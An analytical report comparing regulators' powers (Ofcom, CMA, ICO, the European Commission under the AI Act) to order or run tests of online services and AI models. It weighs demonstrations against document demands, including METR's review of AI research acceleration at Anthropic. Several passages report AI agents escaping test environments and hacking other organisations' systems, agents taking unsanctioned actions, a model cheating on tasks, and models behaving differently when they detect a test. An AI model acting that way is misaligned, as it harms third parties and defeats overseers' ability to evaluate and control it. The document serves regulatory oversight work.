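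OpenMined suggested a different technique called remote execution. Broadly, an outsider sends a program to run on the company's own computers and gets back only the results that both sides have agreed to release. OpenMined's *Response to Ofcom’s Online Safety Information Guidance Consultation* describes most of the necessary technology as ready for testing and recommends a pilot with the government. Remote execution might suit tests on sensitive data, where Ofcom needs a total and has no reason to look at individual users. But an official couldn't watch the system fail and ask why. Ofcom's reply dealt only with screen sharing.

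Finally, two respondents were concerned about the resources that a remote viewing notice would take up. Ofcom answered that a watched test need not cost the provider more than an unwatched one, because officials can clear up the staff's queries during the call, which may save letters and meetings that would otherwise delay the test. That is plausible for a complicated test with an ambiguous notice, but less convincing for a simple one, where the provider would have few queries but would still have to arrange the session, keep personal data off the screen and perhaps have a lawyer listen in. Ofcom also compares only two ways of running the same test. If it could have got the answer from the provider's existing records, the test itself is the main expense, whether or not anyone watches it.

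## Stronger testing powers held by other regulators

Under the Online Safety Act, the company's employees run every test, and Ofcom's officials can only watch. Three other regulators can go further. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can make a large technology company change how it treats real users and report the results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can examine equipment on a company's premises and, with a warrant, operate it. The European Commission can run its own tests on an AI model.

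### The CMA's express power to order tests

Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can designate a very large technology firm as having strategic market status and then set rules for it, called conduct requirements. The status broadly means that the firm has lasting market power and strategic importance in some digital activity. The firm must also have a turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. Google has this status in general search.

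Section 69 allows the CMA to require information relevant to this work from anyone, including a designated firm's competitors and suppliers. Like Ofcom, the CMA can require a company to obtain or generate information. Subsection (5) adds two powers that the Online Safety Act does not state explicitly. The notice may require the recipient to "perform a specified demonstration or test", and may also require it to vary its usual conduct towards some or all of its users.

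The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, say the CMA might ask a firm to demonstrate how an algorithm works, or to run field trials of its algorithms and report the outcomes. The CMA could choose the input data, the parameters and other aspects of the test. Ofcom claims similar control over a test, but it relies on an inference from section 100 and on its own guidance.

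The CMA can also order a company to collect or keep information it would not otherwise have. If a search company deletes its records of displayed results after a day, the CMA could make it keep them for three months. According to its *Digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024), the CMA may also require a firm to show how its code has changed over time, using the version control system where its programmers record each change. Those records would help establish whether the software shown in a watched test is the software in service, which the test alone leaves in doubt.

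The power to vary conduct partly settles how far a company must alter its system to make a test possible, which the Online Safety Act leaves open. The CMA can clearly order a change that users will see. It is less clear that it could order a company to build a new version that no user would see, because subsection (5)(a) is about conduct towards users. The CMA would have to argue that building the version was part of performing the specified test.

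Before it orders a test or a change of conduct, the CMA considers whether the result will provide important evidence, whether the test is feasible and whether it is proportionate. To judge feasibility, it may ask whether the firm already has testing infrastructure and whether the test has a clear method and measures of success. Most firms large enough to be designated constantly test different versions of their products on users, so an order would often mean running another such test on a question the CMA chooses. The CMA expects to send these orders in draft first, whereas it sends drafts of ordinary notices only in certain circumstances.

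### A field trial, worked through

The company and the numbers in this example are invented, but the setting is real. In its *User choice conduct requirement* consultation, the CMA proposed that Google show people a choice screen, where they pick their search engine, at first use and regularly afterwards.

Suppose a search company must already show a choice screen on new phones. Its own engine always comes first, with a larger button than the others. The CMA suspects that this layout steers people away from rivals. Internal documents might reveal why the designers chose the layout, but they would not show how many people would choose differently if it were neutral.

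The CMA therefore sends a draft notice under section 69. For four weeks, the company's software must randomly assign people who set up a new phone in the UK to one of two groups, until each has 20,000 people. One group sees the usual screen. The other sees a neutral screen, with the engines in random order and buttons of equal size. The company must report how many people in each group choose a rival and how many still use one four weeks later. It must also report the kinds of phone in each group, so the CMA can check that the groups are alike.

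The company points out that some people reset a new phone and set it up again, so they could see both screens. The final notice therefore requires the software to keep each account in the group it first joined.

| | Usual screen | Neutral screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 20,000 | 20,000 | |
| Chose a rival engine | 1,200 (6%) | 2,200 (11%) | 5 points |
| Still used a rival after four weeks | 900 (4.5%) | 1,300 (6.5%) | 2 points |

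With groups this large, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4.5 to 5.5 points for the first difference and about 1.6 to 2.4 points for the second.

The neutral layout nearly doubled the number of people who picked a rival, but many of them later switched back. The CMA would have missed this if it had asked only what people chose on the screen. Of those who chose a rival on the usual screen, 75 per cent were still using one four weeks later, against 59 per cent on the neutral screen. The lasting gain is 2 percentage points. If 5 million people a year set up a phone, that is 100,000 people, which may still be enough to justify a new rule.

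A test on a separate copy of the system could not produce these figures, because they depend on what real people do. The random assignment also matters, because if the company had switched everyone to the neutral screen for a month, a rival's advertising campaign in the same month could have caused the change.

The company's engineers still write the code that assigns people to groups and counts their choices. If the neutral screen took two seconds longer to load, some people would probably skip it, and nobody could tell why from the totals. The CMA could reduce this risk by also requiring the company, in the notice, to demonstrate both screens on an ordinary phone.

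A field trial also experiments on people who don't know they are in one. Showing them a different page of search engines does no harm, but loosening a safety filter for 1 per cent of users might harm them. The CMA has to act compatibly with the Human Rights Act 1998, yet when it discusses proportionality, its examples of costs are the time and resources of the firm and of the CMA itself. Ofcom, by contrast, expects to test on live servers only rarely and will consider the effect on users.

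Section 51 of the Act separately lets the CMA make a firm try out a remedy after an investigation has found a competition problem. The explanatory notes give the example of a three-month trial of four choice screen layouts on 1 per cent of users, after which the CMA would impose the layout that worked best. The CMA can require a trial under section 69 much earlier, while it is still trying to find out whether there is a problem.

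There seems to be no public report of the CMA ordering a test or a change of conduct under section 69. Its demands for documents have been more visible so far. For instance, its *Data portability CR notice* requires Google to send periodic reports on its compliance with a requirement about moving users' data.

### When the CMA can watch

The CMA's power to watch a test is narrower than Ofcom's. Under section 71, the CMA can observe a demonstration or test, or supervise a firm generating information, only if it considers that the firm has failed to comply with an information notice or to help an appointed expert. The firm must also be designated or under investigation for a suspected breach. Ofcom can send a remote viewing notice without any earlier failure by the firm.

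The condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because the CMA can decide without going to court that a firm has failed to comply with a notice. An incomplete or inaccurate answer can count as a failure, and so can a test carried out differently from the one in the notice. If the search company had assigned people to the two groups by postcode instead of at random, the CMA could order it to repeat the trial under supervision.

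The CMA could then supervise at the firm's offices or remotely, with the firm's engineers present. Section 71 doesn't extend to premises, equipment or individuals outside the UK, but it covers information and services wherever a firm stores or provides them. An official in London could therefore watch a test on a service that runs on servers abroad, as long as the CMA didn't need access to those servers or to engineers overseas.

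In a digital markets investigation, the CMA can also require an individual in the UK to answer questions, on oath if necessary. It could then ask the engineer who ran a trial why some of the data was missing. Ofcom has a comparable power only once it has opened an investigation.

Under section 71, the CMA's officials only supervise and observe. Under section 79, the CMA can appoint an expert, called a skilled person as in Ofcom's case, who may come closer to operating the system themselves. The firm must give the expert all the assistance they reasonably require, "including access to such business premises, equipment, services, information and individuals", and this duty again covers services provided from abroad. The CMA can appoint a skilled person without any earlier failure by the firm.

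Under the 2024 Act's wording, an expert who needed to test a search algorithm could reasonably ask for a login to it. The Online Safety Act says only "all such assistance", so it is unsettled whether Ofcom's expert could operate a system. A company resisting Ofcom could argue that Parliament mentioned access when it wanted to grant it. Ofcom could reply that the 2024 Act treats access as one form of assistance, so the shorter phrase already covers it. Comparisons between separate Acts seldom decide a case, and either side could win this one.

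Officials with a warrant can operate equipment, but probably not to run a test. Section 75 lets them operate it "for the purpose of producing information", which on its own could include feeding new inputs to an algorithm. However, a court or tribunal can issue the warrant only if there are grounds to suspect that relevant information is already on the premises or accessible from them, which suggests that officials can only retrieve existing records.

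### What the ICO can examine and operate

Section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows the ICO to issue an assessment notice requiring an organisation to let officials assess whether it is complying with data protection law. The ICO can issue one to any organisation that decides how to use personal data or handles it for someone else, whatever its size or market power.

An assessment notice can require the organisation to admit officials to its premises, direct them to documents and equipment, let them examine what they find, and explain it. It can also require the organisation to let them observe the processing of personal data there and interview willing staff. On a photo-sharing site's premises, officials could watch the image filter process users' pictures, because those pictures are often personal data.

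Section 146 doesn't mention tests. The officials could see what the filter did with the uploads that happened to arrive, but it is unclear whether they could insist that staff run 12,000 chosen images through it. Ofcom's power is better for finding out how often a filter misses cropped pictures. The ICO's power has the advantage that it covers the equipment and records surrounding the filter, and the ICO can use it without first finding a failure.

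The organisation's staff normally operate the equipment during an assessment. The notice can require them to "assist" the ICO to view information on it, which implies that they, rather than officials, operate it. Officials may also "inspect or examine" equipment, but Schedule 15 to the same Act, on warrants, weakens any argument that this includes using it. That schedule lets officials "inspect, examine, operate and test" equipment used for personal data, and "operate and test" would add nothing if examining a machine already included operating it.

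The ICO's own staff, unlike Ofcom's, can run a test if they have a warrant. A judge must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or an offence and that evidence of it is on the premises. The ICO must usually have asked for access first and been unreasonably refused, unless the case is urgent or a warning would defeat the purpose.

The ICO can also act quickly in serious cases. An organisation can appeal to a tribunal against an assessment notice, and normally does not have to comply until the time for an appeal has passed. In urgent cases the ICO can shorten this to seven days. If the ICO reasonably suspects a breach or an offence, and explains why it can't wait, it can require access to business premises in less than seven days.

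The ICO can use these powers only for data protection. It could examine whether a chatbot reveals private details about people from its training data, but it would have no basis for testing whether the same chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

### How the European Commission can test an AI model

Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, was written for AI models from the start. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate one on either of two grounds, set out in the current text of the law on the Commission's *Article 92* page.

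The AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The first is to check whether the provider is meeting its duties, if the information already demanded under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks from one of the most capable models, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. On the second ground, the Office does not have to show that document demands have failed.

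The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission can then request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs, or through other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. Commission staff or independent experts then run the evaluation.

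#### The rules on access

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers. Access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It can include the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with it. It can extend to every level of access the provider gives its own employees.

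The Commission has to trust the provider for different things depending on the kind of access it has. Through an API, evaluators choose every input, but the model runs on the provider's servers. They have to trust that the servers are running the right version, with no extra filter in front of it, unless they also have access to the infrastructure and can check.

The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. This could matter a great deal for capability tests, which usually need a version of the model with the refusals removed. The Commission could argue that the refusals are such a constraint, so the provider must supply that version. The argument is strong if the provider's staff already use such a version, since employee-level access would include it. If none exists, the provider could object that a duty to give access doesn't require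 it to train a new one.

The Commission can set minimum standards for speed and capacity. An evaluation of an AI agent may need thousands of long runs, and a slow connection could leave evaluators with too few results to draw any conclusion, even if the provider never refused a request.

It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Otherwise a provider could read the test questions in its own logs and adjust the model before the next round. Without those logs, however, the provider has no record of how outsiders used a powerful system, and would find it harder to challenge a result it thought mistaken or to investigate a security breach.

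#### Who can act as an expert

The Commission can appoint experts from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. Experts must declare their interests and keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements beforehand. It must also consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, or has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

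That last check protects against conflicts of interest, but it may exclude useful people, because organisations with experience testing the most capable models have often gained it by working for the companies that develop them. The Commission takes past contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert, so the number excluded will depend largely on how strictly it applies the test. A provider can submit objections to an expert's independence or qualifications.

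### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It first used them to demand documents. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers and saw the process at first hand, dates the first demands to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

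One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, so it was evidently preparing to test models.

It took its next step because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems in a series of incidents over the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating both companies. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had found the information they volunteered insufficient. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent each company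 two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92 to evaluate any model.

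The Commission could do so before opening formal proceedings, because the implementing rules allow it to use its investigative powers at that stage. If it finds the November replies insufficient, it will also have the first of the two grounds for an evaluation. The Commission reportedly wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments. Logs and internal records are better evidence on those points than a new test. An evaluation would be more useful for finding out whether the current models would try the same thing again.

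#### Whether the Act covers a model still under test

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think it doesn't apply to these incidents. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but argued that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

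The Commission could also rely on the duty of providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not have to show that the Act covers the test itself, at least if the company already had a model on the EU market and the duty applied to that model.

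The official's position would leave a gap in the Commission's testing powers. If the rules start to apply only once a model has escaped or gone on sale, the Commission might have no right under Article 92 to examine a model that is still under control in the laboratory. Its power to examine models directly would then be strongest after release, when the provider has already made the main safety decision.

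### Who has their hands on the system

The powers line up as follows on this one point.

| Power | Who operates the system | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, remote viewing notice | The company's employees, while Ofcom watches | At least seven days' notice |
| CMA, section 69 | The company's employees, sometimes on real users | An information notice, normally sent in draft |
| CMA, section 71 | The company's employees, under CMA supervision | The CMA considers that the firm has failed to comply |
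| CMA, skilled person | Arguably the expert | An appointment by the CMA, or by the firm with its approval |
| ICO, assessment notice | The organisation's staff, while officials view and examine | A notice, which the organisation can appeal |
| ICO, warrant | The ICO's officials | A judge's approval |
| European Commission, Article 92 | The Commission's staff or its experts | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risk |

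Only the Commission can routinely operate a system from outside the company. The ICO needs a judge's approval, and the CMA's clearest way to operate one is through an expert. But direct control would not have helped the CMA with the choice screen. It needed to see how thousands of people used the real product, and even full access to a copy would have given it no users to observe. It therefore had to direct the company's own engineers.

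Evaluators can supply all the inputs themselves when testing most of what an AI model can do, but they need the skill and time to test it well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

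## What a demonstration shows about an AI model that documents do not

A regulator with few skilled staff has a practical reason to start with documents, because the developer has already paid to produce them. Documents can also cover things that no test session could, such as how the developer trained a model, which risks its managers accepted and how its own staff use the model every day. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report alone is 186 pages long (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

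A demonstration can cover the newest model, because the regulator names the version and chooses the conditions, whereas documents fall behind quickly. The August report covered February to July. Anthropic then finished training two more unreleased models between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Documents also rest on the developer's reasoning, which may be poor. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to its sample size, the coarseness of its questions and how they were framed. A demonstration would not have exposed these flaws, because they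 were in Anthropic's argument.

Whether a demonstration or a document is better evidence depends on what the regulator wants to know. The regulator might ask whether the safeguards hold, how the model behaves when it acts on its own, what dangerous things it can do, or whether it is speeding up the developer's research.

### Whether the safeguards hold

A demonstration is very good at proving that safeguards fail. If an official asks a model for instructions to make a nerve agent and gets usable ones, the developer's records of successful refusals hardly matter.

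Records are less reliable for AI models because the developer may not know about a failure. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Documents demanded during those months would presumably have described working classifiers. A test could have exposed the gap if it sent the right questions through the affected part of the service. Once a developer has closed such a gap, though, only its records can show how long it lasted and what got through.

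A test in which nothing goes wrong is much weaker evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how weak. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to some fixed share of harmful requests, and call that share p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all end in a refusal is (1 − p)^n. The regulator can then ask how high p could be before a clean result became implausible. The usual standard is 5 per cent, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

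p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model completes 30 attempts without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 9.5 per cent. A model that failed 9.5 per cent of the time would still get through all 30 attempts in about one test in 20. The regulator can reasonably rule out a failure rate higher than that, but not a rate of 5 per cent or 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper bound.

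| Attempts, all of them refused | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 later attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The last column matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99^100). A test of 30 attempts would probably not reveal the problem, since a model with a 1 per cent failure rate would give no harmful answers in about 74 per cent of such tests.

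Providers can fairly reply that nobody gets 100 attempts, because they monitor accounts and block people who keep asking for dangerous things. Blocking an attacker after ten attempts cuts the chance of success from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. But a demonstration of refusals doesn't show how quickly the provider blocks people, or whether they can open another account. To calculate an attacker's chance of success, the regulator would need the provider's monitoring records as well as the demonstration.

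The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will do. Thirty rewordings of one question will probably succeed or fail together, so the regulator learns little more from them than from a handful of different questions. Skilled attackers look for a weak spot and keep using it, rather than picking requests at random. AISI's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in a recent generation of models, so a two-hour call might well end before even specialists had found one.

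#### What fits into a screen-shared call

An official who reads each answer as it appears might get through 30 attempts in an hour or two. A script on the company's computers could send 3,000 questions in parallel and count the refusals while the official watched. If the model refused every question, this would seem to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to 0.1 per cent.

The company would probably judge the 3,000 answers with an automated grader, a program (often another AI model) that marks each answer as safe or harmful. If the grader marks all 3,000 as safe, and the official reads 100 of them chosen at random and agrees every time, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the share of harmful answers, or some 90 of the 3,000. Unless the regulator has other evidence that the grader is accurate, the large run is little better evidence than the 100 answers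 that a person read.

The regulator could improve on this by preparing a test of the grader in advance. If it mixed 300 answers it knew to be harmful into the pile and the grader caught all of them, the grader would probably miss fewer than 1 per cent of similar answers. A regulator that first sees the grader on the call will have no time to prepare such a test.

### How the model behaves on its own

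Frequency matters just as much for an AI agent, but a fairly short test can be informative because some bad behaviour is common. There were 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's 122 cyber security runs of July 2026, or roughly one for every six runs. If each happened in a separate run, a test of 30 runs under the same conditions would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of showing at least one.

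A demonstration is unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a 30-run test has only a 3 per cent chance of catching it, but a developer whose staff use the agent all day could see it happen every week. The developer's logs will often contain far more runs than any test the regulator could order, and those runs come from real work. An agent may also behave unusually well in a staged test if it recognises that its conduct is being tested, and METR's *Notes* describe recent models as increasingly able to tell such tests from tests of their abilities.

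A document demand for logs and incident reports is probably better than a demonstration for finding rare behaviour. However, the developer must have recorded the behaviour, and must also have recognised it for an incident report to exist. If an agent deletes a file without permission and no monitor flags it, there will be no incident report, though the deletion may still appear in the raw logs. A regulator would therefore benefit from asking for a random sample of raw logs as well as the incidents that the developer noticed.

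Demonstrations are better than documents for finding out what causes a model's behaviour. Logs might show that an agent used a password it had come across by accident, but conditions will differ from one case to the next, so the cause is hard to isolate. In a test, the regulator can require 50 runs in which the instructions forbid using other people's passwords and 50 otherwise identical runs in which they don't mention it. If the agent uses the password in 20 runs without the instruction and 2 runs with it, the instruction clearly reduces the behaviour but does not eliminate it.

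### What dangerous things the model can do

Developers of frontier models usually have extensive capability results, so a regulator should probably read those first. A demonstration adds most when the regulator brings tasks the developer has not used, or when the regulator has reason to doubt how the developer ran a particular test.

Suitable tasks have become hard to find because models now do too well on many of the existing ones. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. A regulator that ordered one of these tests would learn little except that the model scores highly.

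The same problem affects METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI capability. METR gives a model tasks of varying difficulty and measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that length was 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The upper end of the uncertainty range exceeded 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the task length was 27 minutes.

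Before an update in January 2026, METR's set of tasks contained only 14 that would take a person eight hours or more. The update raised that to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, according to Understanding AI. METR is a specialist organisation with years of practice, and it had trouble finding hard enough tasks for models that have since been overtaken. A general regulator ordering its first test of an AI model would find it harder still.

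The 31 long tasks would take skilled people at least 248 hours. A model may finish much faster, but an official on a two-hour call could at most watch it start several of them.

#### Using documents to interpret a test

METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 combined tests with information from the company. METR tested the model before release and used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of the model cheating and helped METR conclude that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR then asked OpenAI a list of questions, which it called an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) counts the answers as evidence that the results were not misleading.

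The GPT-5 case is a good argument against treating a document demand as an easier substitute for a test. Some of the most useful documents are about the test itself. An official who watches a model fail at a chemistry task can't tell whether the developer removed chemistry papers from its training data, trained it to refuse such questions, or had seen it succeed at similar tasks before. An Ofcom-style notice could require the test and this information together, and giving false information could then be an offence.

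### How long real evaluations take

AISI did its 122 cyber security runs in four days, about 30 a day. At that pace, 300 runs would take ten days and 3,000 would take more than three months. More computing power would shorten these times, since runs can happen at the same time, but people still have to read what the agents did.

METR's reviews vary widely in length, mainly because they depend on different amounts of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single internal document and called the review relatively lightweight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that developers use internally, involved four companies and had a one-month assessment window. METR's study of research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time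 staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Exercise | Time | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| A screen-shared call (hypothetical) | 2 hours | About 30 answers, if an official reads each one |
| AISI's cyber security tests, July 2026 | 4 days | 122 runs |
| METR, agents inside developers | 1 month | 4 companies |
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | About 2.5 full-time staff and 15 interviews |

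A call can still be useful as a check on a longer test. The company could carry out 300 runs over ten days and keep complete logs. During the call, the official could open the logs of 20 runs chosen at random, ask about odd results and have staff repeat two or three runs. Ofcom would have to justify the ten days as necessary and proportionate. The arithmetic above is probably the best justification, because it shows what a shorter test could not rule out.

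### Whether AI is speeding up the developer's research

If a developer's models help build their successors, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than regulators expect. A demonstration can show a model writing training code or designing an experiment, but not how much faster the company is progressing as a result, because measuring that requires comparing the whole company's output over several years.

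METR's assessment of Anthropic, which relied on internal data and interviews, is the fullest public attempt to answer the question. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

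METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

#### How METR reached the figure

METR used an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

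Including the unreleased models made a difference. An earlier estimate of 1.7, which Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, left them out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), the blogger thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still have argued for one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace. A regulator that competently tested every model on sale might have reached the same conclusion.

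Internal data also helped METR narrow down the cause of the acceleration. Training with more computing power can make models improve faster, but METR had seen the figures and was confident that this did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

Staff estimated much larger gains in their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because one person's gain is not the company's. Both figures could still be right. Suppose that AI makes 60 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 40 per cent unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.4 + 0.6/12 = 0.45 of the original time,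 so it goes about 2.2 times faster. A demonstration would show officials the work that AI speeds up, but they would need the company's records to learn how much other work there was.

The estimate has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on these may be faster than on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025, which would make any later period look fast. Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The direction of the change seems much better established than its size.

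A regulator that doubted the scores could have checked them by making Anthropic re-run a sample of the benchmarks on the old and new models, if the company had kept the old ones. But the scores are only an input to the calculation, and most of the dispute is about how to interpret them.

#### What the August report left out

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

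METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nonetheless agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

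Both versions could be literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. A document demand is suited to finding this kind of problem, because the regulator can ask for the private version, the drafts and the data behind a published sentence. No test of the models would have revealed how uncertain the company was.

#### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's assessment that was not already public, and it did so extensively. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and to publish its main conclusions about risk freely.

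Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is hard to dismiss, because a public explanation of how to accelerate AI research could well increase the danger METR was measuring. But the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgment more than METR itself thought ideal. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

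Anthropic has since given METR broader access for other work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under terms announced in October, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks but can still require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

A regulator with a power like Ofcom's over AI developers could obtain evidence that a developer can refuse to give METR. Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data, including some for data it considered too sensitive. Commercial secrecy is no ground for refusing an Ofcom notice, so the regulator could see such data, even if it generally could not publish it. The public would still have to rely on the regulator's judgment, but the company would not have invited the regulator and could not edit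 its conclusions.

The regulator would also need time and the chance to ask follow-up questions. METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a single notice with a fixed list of questions would probably have misled it. METR met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well, and interviewed about 15 staff. A regulator with Ofcom's powers could send further notices, but it could not compel interviews like these until it had opened an investigation.

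## How a test run by the provider can mislead

A provider can run the test a regulator asked for, report every number truthfully and let an official watch, and the result can still misrepresent the system people use. Sometimes the company has designed the product to do well only when it is being tested. Sometimes the staff gave up after a few failed attempts, with no intent to cheat. An AI model may also detect signs of a test and behave differently.

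### Software that detects the test

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the pollution limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. In the official test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software checked for signs of the test, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. When it detected them, it ran the full controls on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. In ordinary driving, it reduced those controls.

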